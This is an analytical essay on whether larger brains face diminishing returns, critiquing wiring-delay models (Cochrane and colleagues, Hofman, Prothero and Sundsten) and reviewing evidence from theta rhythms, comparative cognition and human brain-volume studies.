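Humans may have both a slow theta rhythm and a faster one like that of rodents. In *Functionally distinct high and low theta oscillations in the human hippocampus*, Goyal, Miller and colleagues (2020) recorded from 14 patients as they moved along a virtual track and found rhythms at about 3 and 8 Hz. The faster rhythm was prominent toward the back of the hippocampus, which corresponds to the part researchers usually study in rodents. Its frequency often rose with movement speed, as in rodents, while the slower rhythm showed no reliable relationship with speed. Many human recordings come from farther forward, which may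 have made human theta look slower than it is.

The frequency also depends on the task. In *Low-frequency theta oscillations in the human hippocampus during real-world and virtual navigation*, Bohbot, Copara and colleagues (2017) found rhythms of 7 to 9 Hz during both real and virtual movement, though the frequency was typically lower in the virtual task. Most earlier human studies had used virtual navigation, whereas rodents in experiments usually walk around.

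A remaining difference is that human theta is intermittent. In five people walking along learned routes, Seeber, Stangl and colleagues (2025) detected it about 21 percent of the time, in bouts of roughly half a second (*Human neural dynamics of real-world and imagined navigation*). In a moving rodent it can continue for many seconds. Brain size is unlikely to explain the difference, because *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports short bouts in marmosets and bats too, and many bats have brains no heavier than a rat's.

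Data from other primates do not show a smooth decline in frequency with brain size either. *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus* reports a peak below 5 Hz in macaques, lower than in marmosets, as the size hypothesis predicts. But *Theta- and gamma-band oscillatory uncoupling in the macaque hippocampus* reports a peak near 8 Hz that is strongest during rest and early sleep, not active exploration.

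We therefore cannot yet use theta to choose between the two explanations. If the 2 to 3 Hz rhythm is the human counterpart of rodent theta, at least one rhythm has slowed in larger brains, and distance is a plausible cause. If the 8 Hz rhythm is the counterpart, theta has kept its tempo like most other rhythms, but it occurs in short bouts, so it is unclear how well it coordinates the whole hippocampus.

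A slower theta rhythm would raise latency but need not reduce throughput. Mertens and colleagues suggest that more groups of neurons could interact within a longer cycle, allowing a person to hold more items in mind. If one group fires in each cycle of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, a theta cycle at 8 Hz has room for five groups, and one at 2.5 Hz has room for 16. The hippocampus would still process 40 groups a second at the slower rhythm, but each theta cycle would take 400 milliseconds instead of 125.

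## Estimating an optimum from signal travel and synapse time

Giving each neuron more connections reduces the time signals spend at synapses, but the extra wiring widens the brain, so signals spend longer in axons. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick looked for the best compromise between the two delays. They were engineers at BT Laboratories, the research arm of a British telephone company.

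They define an intelligent system as one that compares its current surroundings with memories of past states and actions, and they consider it more intelligent the more memory it can compare in a given time. They treat every synapse as one memory element and assume that each incoming signal must be able to reach all of them, because "anything less is partial processing". They then measure the brain's efficiency by how quickly a signal can reach every synapse.

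### Steps and distance

If every element connects to I others, a signal can reach I elements after one step, I² after two and I^P after P steps. To reach all M elements, I^P must equal M, so

P = log M / log I.

Each step takes about 2 milliseconds, the time a signal needs to cross a chemical synapse. *Average Path Length in Complex Networks* (2007) gives the same formula for estimating path length in a random network.

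The model needs I × M / 2 paths to connect the elements. Cochrane and colleagues assume that volume grows in proportion to the number of paths, so the brain's width grows as the cube root of I. Signals travel at 10 meters per second. The paper gives three cases, each with 10^15 synapses:

| Brain | Connections, I | Steps, P | Synapse time (ms) | Width | Travel time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
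| Binary | 2 | 50 | 100 | 1.25 cm | 1 |
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 | 10 cm | 10 |
| Fully connected | 10^15 | 1 | 2 | 100 m | 10,000 |

The binary brain is tiny, but its signals have to cross 50 synapses. In the fully connected brain, signals cross only one synapse but take ten seconds to travel. The normal brain lies between these extremes, and its travel and synapse delays are equal.

Real nervous systems show the same trade-off. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths* compared the networks of a roundworm and a primate cortex with versions rewired to use the shortest possible connections, and attributed the short paths in the originals to their long-distance links. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* found that three-quarters of all neuron pairs in a fly's brain have at most two other neurons between them. A typical neuron there has hundreds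 of partners. In an electronic circuit with about as many units, each connected to only a few others, a typical pair has 60 units between them.

Cochrane and colleagues next varied the number of connections from 2 to 100,000 and the speed of signals along axons from 1 to 400 meters per second. They found a broad plateau of good performance. The human brain was 20 to 30 percent below the best point, which lay at about twice the brain's present volume. They concluded that the human brain is close to the limit for any system built from neurons.

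### Checking the arithmetic

The paper's widths for the two extreme brains are inconsistent with its volume rule. Under that rule, if a brain with 10,000 connections per element is 10 centimeters wide, the binary brain should be about 0.6 centimeters wide and the fully connected one about 460 meters. The table below is recalculated from the paper's constants and adds three intermediate cases.

| Connections, I | Steps, P | Synapse time (ms) | Width | Travel time (ms) | Total (ms) |
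|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.8 | 99.7 | 0.6 cm | 0.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 2.2 cm | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| 900 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 4.5 cm | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 10 cm | 10 | 17.5 |
| 20,000 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 12.6 cm | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 2 | 464 m | 46,400 | 46,400 |

The total is lowest at about 900 connections, where the brain has 9 percent of the normal brain's volume. Doubling the normal brain's volume by doubling its connections makes the brain 12 percent slower. So with axon speed held constant, the model's optimum is a brain much smaller than normal.

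The total also changes little over a wide range. A brain with 100 connections per element responds about as quickly as one with 10,000, and both take at most 20 percent longer than the best. This flatness, the most reliable result in the paper, arises because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of I, and the width only on its cube root. Cochrane and colleagues point out that the plateau allows for large errors in the constants.

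Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the assumptions can move the optimum a long way. The paper gives M as both 10^14 and 10^15, and other sources disagree too. *The Human Connectome* gives 10^15 connections for the whole brain but only 10^13 for the cortex. Using 10^14 lowers the best number of connections only from 900 to about 800. Axon speed matters more. At 3.9 meters per second, the median in the large database of patients, the best number is about 200. Assuming a single speed is also crude, because *The brain timewise* gives delays of 3 to 300 milliseconds between the human hemispheres.

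A more basic problem is that M is the number of synapses, while 10,000 is the number of connections per neuron. If each synapse were a unit with 10,000 connections, the normal brain would need 5 × 10^18 paths, or 50 million for each of its 10^11 neurons. The units in the random-network formula should be neurons. With 10^11 neurons, P falls to 2.75 and the best number of connections falls to about 550, which again means a smaller brain.

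### Why the delays need not be equal

Cochrane and colleagues argue that a brain is best matched when synapse time, travel time and the duration of a nerve pulse are equal, which they say happens when the brain is about 10 centimeters wide. They take this as evidence that the brain's connectivity is close to ideal for its components.

The total delay is shortest when one more connection saves as much synapse time as it adds in travel time, not when the two delays are equal. In the recalculated model, the delays are equal at about 5,200 connections, where they total 16.1 milliseconds. The minimum total is 14.6 milliseconds, at which point synapse time is more than twice travel time.

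The match with pulse width is also doubtful. The paper assumes that a neuron can send about 100 pulses a second, which allows 10 milliseconds for each. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, put the duration of a pulse at about one millisecond. Ten milliseconds may be a reasonable interval between pulses, but that is different from pulse width, and there is no clear reason why a signal should cross the brain in exactly one interval.

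### Whether faster axons favor a larger brain

The recalculation above is not quite fair to the paper because it holds axon speed constant, whereas Cochrane and colleagues also varied speed to find their optimum. They estimate that doubling axon speed quadruples the brain's volume. This makes the brain 1.59 times as wide, but signals still cross it about 25 percent faster.

By this rule, a brain of the present volume could respond in about 13.1 milliseconds if it dropped to 900 connections and used the freed space for faster axons. The normal brain, at 17.5 milliseconds, would then be 25 percent below the best speed, in line with the paper's 20 to 30 percent. Doubling the volume as well would save only another 0.3 milliseconds, so almost all of the improvement comes from rewiring.

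The rule cannot produce a best size by itself, because it implies that a larger brain with faster axons is always slightly quicker. The peak in the paper presumably comes from blood vessels. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that vessels take up 7 percent of the brain and that their share doubles each time the brain doubles in radius. When they discuss axon speed, however, they seem to apply the same increase to each doubling of volume, which reduces the 25 percent gain to 15 percent and eventually reverses it. Hofman gives a share of only about 4 percent for humans and thinks blood vessels are unlikely to limit brain size.

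The rule also leaves out the extra length of axon that a wider brain needs. In a brain made entirely of myelinated axons, this would cancel the gain, because doubling the axons' diameter would also double the distance. The best number of connections would still be about 900, with a total delay of about 13 milliseconds, whatever the brain's size. Wen and Chklovskii's formula for long-range delay likewise includes the number of neurons but not axon thickness.

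Real brains also contain other tissue, so faster axons can still help somewhat, especially if only a few widen. But the model gives no good reason to place the optimum at twice the present volume. The absolute size is also doubtful, because a sphere 10 centimeters wide holds only about 520 cubic centimeters, and twice that is still less than the volume of a living human brain.

### Whether every signal must reach every memory

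Soon after the work became public, the anthropologist Robert Barton challenged the assumption that a signal has to reach the whole brain. He objected that processing information does not necessarily involve the whole brain, in a Reuters story reposted in Porter's *Brain Not Evolving Any Time Soon* (1997). He also raised the possibility of new or more specialized structures, which Hofman later granted.

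This objection is strong because it greatly changes the model's result. Suppose the signal from a face has to reach only a tenth of the brain's synapses, all in one region. The signal needs 3.5 steps instead of 3.75, and the region is less than half as wide as the brain, so the total time falls from 17.5 to 11.6 milliseconds. A larger brain could then add more regions of the same size without slowing the work inside any of them. The greater distances would slow only tasks that combine information from several regions.

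Cochrane and colleagues describe an exception to their assumption. When speed matters more than an intelligent reaction, the body uses short routes through the spinal cord with as few synapses as possible. A search of all memory may therefore be least likely in the tasks where a few milliseconds matter most.

In the model, connections help only by reducing the number of steps a signal needs, but they may have other benefits. Wen and Chklovskii assume that connections are valuable in themselves, for learning and memory. They say that nobody knows how to weigh this benefit against delay, so they hold the number of connections constant and minimize delay alone. They estimate that signals would take seconds to cross a human cortex in which every neuron could connect to every other, compared with about 20 milliseconds if each neuron has one long-range connection. For the mouse, the figures are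 50 milliseconds and 0.6 milliseconds. This supports the claim that full connection is hopeless in a large brain, but it does not identify a best brain size.

### One signal or many

The amount of memory a brain can compare per unit of time depends on how much memory it has and how quickly it can search that memory. The model varies only the search speed. It enlarges the brain by adding connections or thickening axons, while the amount of memory, M, stays the same. It therefore cannot show what a brain gains from more neurons and synapses, which is the usual question about brain size.

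The paper's own definition of intelligence favors larger brains more. If the number of synapses doubled and each kept 10,000 connections, the brain would be 26 percent wider and a full comparison would take about 20 milliseconds instead of 17.5. But each signal would be compared with twice as much memory, so the amount compared per millisecond would rise by 73 percent. If the axons' extra length also adds volume, the gain is still about 60 percent. The gain shrinks toward 41 percent with each further doubling, so under this definition returns diminish but there is no optimum size.

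Even this underestimates a large brain, because it assumes the brain handles one signal at a time. If an axon can carry 100 pulses a second, a new comparison can start every 10 milliseconds, even though each takes 17.5 milliseconds to finish. Different regions can also work on different signals at once.

Other authors measure the brain by throughput. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, suggests counting synapse operations per second. *Neural Networks* assumes 10 pulses a second and more than 10^14 synapses, which gives about 10^15 operations per second. Doubling the synapses at the same firing rate would double this figure, regardless of axon length.

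A count of operations has the opposite weakness, since it treats every operation as equally useful. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits a second, based on measurements of perception, action and imagination. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the eyes alone deliver about 100 million bits a second. Most of the brain's parallel work evidently does not appear as separate choices in behavior, so adding more parallel work would not necessarily make a person more capable.

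But the low rate of behavior also makes the model's delays look unimportant. At 10 bits a second, each bit takes 100 milliseconds on average. Cochrane and colleagues give a similar figure for the time between seeing a threat and moving a muscle. The difference between 17.5 and 14.6 milliseconds is only 3 percent of 100 milliseconds, though it could add up if a decision required several passes through the brain.

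### How the estimate spread

The paper appeared on Cochrane's website, and *New Scientist* reported the work in January 1997. The paper is inconsistent about how much improvement remains, placing humans 20 to 30 percent below the optimum in one passage and within 10 to 20 percent of the maximum in another. Newspapers reported the smaller estimate of room for improvement. In *The limits of intelligence*, published in *The Independent*, Arthur (1997) wrote that humans could improve their data processing by "20 per cent at most".

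Hofman later brought the estimate into the scientific literature, citing the web page and repeating both the 20 to 30 percent figure and the doubling of volume without testing the calculation. Hofman also writes that the brain seems to have no "incremental improvement path", a phrase Winter had used in *New Scientist*. Hofman's own limit of 3,500 cubic centimeters is based on the anatomy of primate brains, not on this model, and does not confirm the model's optimum.

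## Estimating a maximum by extrapolating primate anatomy

The cortex takes up a larger share of the brain in larger primates, mainly because white matter expands. Hofman's limit extrapolates this trend, which would eventually leave no room for the cerebellum, the brain stem and the other parts Hofman calls subcortical. Hofman assumes that processing power is greatest at the brain size where the total volume of these parts peaks. Hofman (2001) concluded in *Brain evolution in hominids* that humans "have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and later reviews repeat the argument.

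### Subtracting the cortex from the brain

Hofman fitted power laws to measurements from anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans). Gray matter grows as the 0.985 power of brain volume, V, and white matter as the 1.241 power. Doubling V therefore multiplies gray matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. Subtracting both from V leaves the subcortical volume, S:

S = V − 0.42·V^0.985 − 0.071·V^1.241.

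The constants 0.42 and 0.071 are a reconstruction from Hofman's other figures, including a prediction of 1,470 cubic centimeters of white matter in a brain of 3,000. They give these volumes, in cubic centimeters:

| Brain, V | Gray matter | White matter | Left over, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a monkey) | 39 | 22 | 39 |
| 1,400 (a human) | 527 | 570 | 303 |
| 3,575 | 1,328 | 1,823 | 424 |
| 6,200 | 2,284 | 3,611 | 305 |
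| 8,750 | 3,207 | 5,537 | 6 |

When a brain of human size gains one cubic centimeter, gray matter takes up 0.37 of it and white matter 0.50, which leaves 0.12 for the rest of the brain. When the brain reaches about 3,600 cubic centimeters, white matter takes up 0.63 of each added cubic centimeter and nothing is left for the rest. Beyond that size, the cortex grows by more than the whole brain does, so the other parts have to shrink.

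Hofman estimates that S peaks at a brain volume of 3,575 cubic centimeters and falls to zero near 8,750. The second number adds little to the first because gray matter is almost proportional to brain volume, so a white matter exponent of 1.241 puts the zero at about 2.45 times the peak volume, regardless of the constants.

The height of the peak is less certain. Hofman's maximum for S is 366 cubic centimeters, not 424. Constants of 0.503 and 0.063 give 366 and keep the peak and zero at the same brain volumes, but they give a 3,000-cubic-centimeter brain only 1,300 cubic centimeters of white matter. No single pair of constants therefore fits all the published figures. With either pair, humans are at 72 percent of the maximum, slightly above Hofman's two-thirds.

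The curve is also very flat near the top. S would reach 97 percent of its maximum in a brain twice the human volume, and would not fall back to the human value until the brain reached about 6,200 cubic centimeters. So even if subcortical volume measured processing power, a primate brain more than four times the size of ours would have as much of it as ours. The peak would be 40 percent above the human level, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans have nearly reached the limit.

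### How far the peak can move

Hofman gives the white matter exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, which for these primates is probably near 150 cubic centimeters. If white matter volume at that size is held constant, raising the exponent to 1.261 moves the peak down to about 2,600 cubic centimeters, and S reaches zero at about 6,400. Lowering the exponent to 1.221 moves the peak up to about 5,200, and S reaches zero at about 12,900.

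The peak is so sensitive because white matter's share of the brain grows only as V^0.241. The brain has to grow by about half for that share to rise by a tenth. If primates had 10 percent less white matter at every brain size than the formula gives, the peak would move to about 5,700.

Errors of that size are quite possible, since sources disagree about the share of white matter even in humans. Hofman's figures put it at about 44 percent of the cortex. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate*, measured it at 48 percent of the cerebrum, which is the brain without the cerebellum and brain stem. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* puts it closer to 60 percent. Some of the difference comes from where each study draws the boundaries.

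Later estimates of the exponent are a bigger problem for the model. Most of them relate white matter to gray matter instead of to the whole brain, and on that basis Hofman's exponent is 1.241/0.985, or about 1.26. Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10 using MRI scans of 14 primate species, from a galago to humans, and they cite earlier estimates of 1.12 and 1.14. The table below shows where the peak would be under several exponents, with the same formula for gray matter and the same pivot at 150 cubic centimeters.

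| Source | White-to-gray exponent | Peak of S (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Allman, 45 mammals | 1.28 | 2,600 |
| Hofman, anthropoid primates | 1.26 | 3,600 |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, primates without humans | 1.18 | 24,000 |
| Ardesch and colleagues, primates with humans | 1.10 | 16 million |

The last peak would require a brain of 16 cubic meters, which is effectively no limit. These figures depend heavily on the choice of pivot. Moving the pivot to human size lowers the last two peaks to about 8,400 and 160,000 cubic centimeters, still far above Hofman's.

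The newer exponents are uncertain too. Ardesch and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.21. With the pivot at 150, even the upper end would put the peak near 10,500 cubic centimeters, and an exponent below 1 would mean that white matter grows more slowly than gray. But they had only one brain each for several species, and they combined scans of living animals with scans of preserved brains. The interval from Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 1.08 to 1.29, includes Hofman's value. The data therefore do not rule out a peak at 3,575 cubic centimeters, but they are far from establishing one.

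The estimate also relies on extrapolating far beyond the data, since the peak lies at two and a half times human brain volume. Humans are the only living primates with brains much larger than 500 cubic centimeters, so a single species determines the upper part of the line. A power law with an exponent of 0.77, fitted to S directly, would do almost as well over the range that living primates cover. It agrees with the reconstructed curve at 100 and 1,400 cubic centimeters and stays within about 10 percent of it in between, but it never peaks. At 8,750 cubic centimeters, it predicts a subcortical volume of about 1,250, whereas Hofman's method predicts zero. The peak therefore depends on the decision to fit the cortex and treat everything else as a remainder.

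### Whether the remainder measures processing power

Hofman elsewhere treats the complexity of the cortex's circuitry as a measure of intelligence. In the model, the cortex keeps growing past 3,575 cubic centimeters, so by that measure intelligence could still increase with brain size. Hofman answers that primates with very large brains, for example over 5 kilograms, may become less able to integrate information despite having more cortical neurons.

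The cortex may need the rest of the brain to grow with it. The cerebellum exchanges signals with much of the cortex, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that the two gain neurons together across several groups of mammals, with about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. A cortex that outgrew the cerebellum might well work less effectively.

However, that argument is about the ratio of subcortical tissue to cortex, which does not peak at 3,575. In the reconstructed model, the ratio by volume is 0.64 in a monkey, 0.28 in a human, and 0.13 in a brain at the supposed optimum. If a falling ratio reduced processing power, the losses would have begun long before the human brain reached its present size. If only the absolute amount of subcortical tissue matters, Hofman needs another reason why a larger cortex could not make good use of the same amount.

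Volume is also a poor measure of what subcortical tissue can do. Excluding the cortex and cerebellum, an elephant's brain weighs 565 grams and a human's weighs 118, yet each contains about 0.7 billion neurons. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues found only 88 million neurons in 216 grams of the same structures in the minke whale.

Hofman's second argument is about connections. The human cerebrum has about six times as many myelinated axons as a rhesus macaque's but only three times as many processing units (small columns of neurons). Each unit therefore has about twice as many axons, though there are a third fewer axons per possible pair of units. Hofman expects that beyond the limit, the number of units would increase without a matching increase in connections, so wiring would become more local.

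The volume model gives no reason for connections to stop increasing at that point. White matter triples between the peak and the zero. *The human and mammalian cerebrum scale by computational power and information resistance* (de Lussanet, 2013) proposes that long connections carry information less effectively as the brain grows, which could explain a stop. But this trend is gradual and spans mammals, including those with much smaller brains than ours, so it doesn't particularly support a turning point at 3,575 cubic centimeters.

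### What an unchanged plan would require

Hofman limits the conclusion to the existing "Bauplan", or body plan. This is a more modest claim than one about a physical limit, but it requires deciding which proportions count as part of the plan.

Hofman reports that the cerebellum occupies about 10 to 15 percent of the brain in different orders of mammals. For a brain of 3,575 cubic centimeters, Hofman's subcortical volume is 366 cubic centimeters. A cerebellum occupying 10 percent of the brain would take up 358 of these, leaving only 8 cubic centimeters for the brain stem, the thalamus and all the other subcortical parts, which together weigh 118 grams in a human.

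So the plan would have to change before the brain reached the supposed optimum. If the cerebellum kept a 10 percent share and the other subcortical parts stayed at their human size, the space would run out at a brain volume of about 3,000 cubic centimeters with the first pair of constants and about 2,000 with the second. Hofman could take this as evidence for an even lower limit, but it is at least as likely that the cortex would grow more slowly than the fitted lines predict, because the subcortical parts of a real brain do not simply fill whatever space the cortex leaves.

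Some changes of this kind have already happened in human evolution. Hofman cites evidence that certain human prefrontal regions are larger or smaller than expected from other apes, and that the white matter beneath the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large. These changes are modest compared with a new brain structure, but a modest change in the growth of white matter is enough to move the peak by thousands of cubic centimeters.

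### The openings beneath the folds

An older model, from J. W. Prothero and J. W. Sundsten in 1984, gives a similar size but is based on the gyri, the ridges between the grooves of a folded cortex. Fibers can enter or leave a gyrus only through the opening at its base, where it meets the white matter. Prothero and Sundsten called this opening the gyral window.

As Hofman explains the model, more folding keeps connections short but makes each gyrus narrower. With extreme folding, the openings through which fibers reach the gyri would close, and the neurons there would lose contact with the rest of the brain. In the model, the total area of these openings peaks at a brain size of 2,800 cubic centimeters, twice the human volume. In a larger brain, the cortex would have more surface but less room for fibers to reach it, so its parts would exchange less information and take longer to respond.

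This model has a clearer link to brain function than Hofman's, because it measures the route that long-range signals have to take. But the openings limit communication only if fibers fill them, and more fibers could pass through if they were thinner. Local processing within the gyri could also keep increasing after the total area of the openings began to fall.

The total window peaks when the brain reaches 2,800 cubic centimeters, but the cortical surface is still growing at that point, so the window per square centimeter of cortex must start to shrink earlier. If access to the white matter is what matters, the model predicts diminishing returns at smaller sizes, perhaps including our own.

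The agreement between the figures of 2,800 and 3,575 could easily be a coincidence. The two models measure different things, and the reported error in a single exponent is enough to put Hofman's peak anywhere from 2,600 to 5,200.

### Brains already beyond the limit

Several whale species and the elephant have brains larger than these supposed limits. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues report a brain mass of almost 8 kilograms for the sperm whale. At that size, the primate formula would leave only about 150 cubic centimeters for everything outside the cortex. The table below compares measured masses with the formula's predictions, in grams, for two brains whose parts researchers have weighed separately. The whale figures are doubled from measurements of the right half of the brain.

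| | Minke whale | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 2,684 | 4,619 |
| Gray matter of the cortex | 1,137 | 1,432 |
| White matter of the cortex | 901 | 1,382 |
| Cerebellum | 416 | 1,172 |
| Other parts outside the cortex | 216 | 565 |
| Total outside the cortex | 632 | 1,736 |
| Predicted total outside the cortex | 405 | 404 |

Hofman's maximum for tissue outside the cortex is 366 cubic centimeters, and the elephant has nearly five times that much. Its white matter weighs just over half the 2,500 grams the formula predicts, and its cerebellum makes up a quarter of the brain. The sei whale in *Lateralized cerebellar connectivity differentiates auditory pathways in echolocating and non-echolocating whales* has a brain of 2,864 cubic centimeters, just above Prothero and Sundsten's limit. Its cerebellum is about 378 cubic centimeters, slightly more than Hofman's maximum for all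 tissue outside the cortex.

Hofman can fairly reply that the model covers only primates, since Mota and colleagues found that different groups of mammals do not share one rule for white matter. The elephant may need less white matter because its cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons. By the primate rule for cortical mass, a primate with a brain of 3,575 cubic centimeters would have about 42 billion cortical neurons, and many of them would need long axons.

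Prothero and Sundsten cannot use the same defense, because they modeled folding in mammals generally. Their model allows larger brains, but it predicts that the total window area in an elephant or a large whale is already past its maximum. Measuring the windows in those brains would test this prediction more directly than extrapolating from primates.

The elephant shows that a mammal's brain can exceed the 3,575 cubic centimeters in Hofman's model and still have plenty of room outside the cortex. But this isn't evidence that a primate's brain could do the same while keeping its neurons densely packed, and no living primate has a brain large enough to test this.

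## Do larger brains show the predicted losses?

If wiring and delay make extra brain tissue less useful, living animals should show some of the effects. The table below lists the main predictions and the results so far.

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each added gram of brain brings less ability than the last | Behavioral tests on many species, test scores in humans | Undecided: the tests are too coarse and human brains too similar in size |
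| Ability peaks at some brain size and then falls | Primates from monkeys to great apes | No sign of a peak in this range |
| Larger brains have relatively fewer connections between the hemispheres | Fiber counts in seven mammals, scans of 138 people | Supported across species, weakly supported among humans |
| Larger brains respond more slowly | Brain recordings in several primates, human reaction times | Supported across species, too small an effect to detect among humans |
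| Performance falls beyond two to two and a half times human brain size | None | Untestable in living primates |

### Brain size and ability across species

The best evidence against large losses comes from primates. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicted cognitive ability across nonhuman primates better than the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls the result counterintuitive and lists two studies that disagree. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the quotient fails, for example, to rank capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the order of their cognitive ability.

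Later work mostly agrees with Deaner. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* found that brain size was related to scores from two earlier meta-analyses, which covered 15 and 19 primate genera. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, the best predictors of primate cognition are absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

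These results make it unlikely that ability peaks at a brain size between a small monkey's and a great ape's, because absolute size would then predict ability poorly. Living primates with a higher neocortex ratio also tend to do better. This is relevant to Hofman's limit, which assumes that a brain loses processing power when its cortex leaves too little room for everything else.

But large-brained primates also have large bodies. *Whatever you want*, a study of how reliable such comparisons are, reports that body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size between primates. Anything else that comes with a large body, such as a longer life, could therefore contribute to the correlation. The study also reports that research on primate brain evolution usually produces inconsistent results.

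*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the largest comparison, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues used two simple tests of self-control in a 2014 study of 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then used a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go around to the opening instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, while a species' social group size was not a strong predictor.

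Some animals with very small brains do well at the cylinder task. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) found that great tits succeeded 80 percent of the time, almost as often as crows and apes, with a brain 0.1 percent of the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that those three birds match great apes. *Bird brains*, Chappell's (2016) commentary on that study, notes that absolute brain size did predict performance among the birds, even though they equaled primates with much larger brains.

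Tighter packing of neurons could explain some of this, but it could hardly explain the great tit's score. The bird's brain is about the size of a mouse brain, which has 71 million neurons. To match a chimpanzee's 30 billion, the bird would need more than 400 times as many neurons as the mouse in the same space.

A likelier explanation is that the cylinder task is too easy to separate capable species. If a great tit scores 80 percent, an ape can score at most 20 points higher, however much more capable it is. Scores would then level off among large-brained species even if wiring caused no losses. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports that guppies do about as well as mammals and birds on similar tasks. It also describes a much harder task, in which an animal must choose the smaller of two pieces of food to receive the larger. None of eight cleaner fish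 learned it, but chimpanzees have failed it too. Neither kind of task can therefore show how much an extra 100 grams of brain adds to an animal's abilities.

Plotting brain size on a logarithmic scale can also hide steeply diminishing returns per gram. If scores rise by five points with each doubling of brain mass, the plot is a straight line. Yet a five-point gain takes 50 extra grams of tissue for a 50-gram brain and 200 extra grams for a 200-gram brain.

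Results outside the primates are mixed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, calls the link between brain size and cognition highly controversial. It cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size, not absolute size, predicted success at solving a problem, and a comparison of dog breeds in which larger-brained breeds were better at holding back an action. The dogs are particularly interesting because, as one species, they probably share much the same wiring plan, though breeders have also selected them for temperament and trainability.

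### Mass, neurons and the largest brains

Even with a good test, the measured returns to brain size would depend on whether size means brain mass or number of neurons. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* found that, across five hoofed mammals, brain mass varied 9.1-fold but the number of neurons only 5.0-fold. If ability were exactly proportional to the number of neurons in these animals, it would grow only as about the 0.73 power of brain mass, so returns to tissue would diminish even though returns to neurons were constant. Plotting scores against cortical neurons would show whether returns to neurons also diminish, unless the test itself levels off.

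Elephants and whales have the largest brains of all, but they are hard to use as a test of diminishing returns. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that they devote more brain tissue to bodily functions than humans do. An elephant's brain has ten times the mass of a chimpanzee's but slightly fewer neurons in the cortex. If an elephant solved problems about as well as a chimpanzee, the reason could be diminishing returns to brain mass or simply the similar number of cortical neurons.

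Comparable tests are also hard to design. An elephant explores objects with its trunk, and a whale cannot reach into a cylinder. A low score might reflect the animal's body or senses, and researchers could not infer from a high score how well a primate's brain would work at the same size.

### Brain volume and test scores in humans

Comparing people avoids most of these problems, because they share a body plan and can take the same test. Researchers express the relation between brain volume and test scores as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. When nothing else is controlled for, r² is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with variation in brain volume.

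*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) analyzed scans of 13,608 adults in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British people. The participants had two minutes to answer 13 questions on verbal and numerical reasoning. After controls for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, brain volume correlated with scores at r = 0.19. It explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores beyond what the controls explained, which is less than the square of 0.19 (3.6 percent) because brain volume varies with sex and height. An extra 100 cubic centimeters went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, which would be about 2 points on an IQ scale.

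A short test gives noisy scores, which lowers the correlation. Nave and colleagues estimate that a perfectly reliable test would give a correlation of about 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 for general intelligence in 18,426 UK Biobank participants.

The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation of 0.24, which is in the same range. It combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people. It also recalculated the result under hundreds of reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. These estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Early studies reported much stronger correlations, beginning with 0.51 in a sample of 40 students in 1991.

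Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, mapped the cortex in 38,379 people from three British cohorts to see where in the brain the relation arises. The association between general cognitive ability and the local size or shape of the cortex varied by location and was nowhere stronger than 0.17. Nave and colleagues found a stronger association for gray matter volume (0.13) than for white matter volume (0.06). This difference is weak evidence that a larger brain needs much of its white matter just to stay connected, because the two volumes tend to rise together.

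Nave and colleagues describe the overall relation as linear, but note that it seems weaker or even absent at the extremes of the distribution. This is not good evidence of diminishing returns, because few people have brains that small or that large, so the slope there is uncertain. Diminishing returns would also make the relation steepest among the smallest brains, but it seems to weaken there too.

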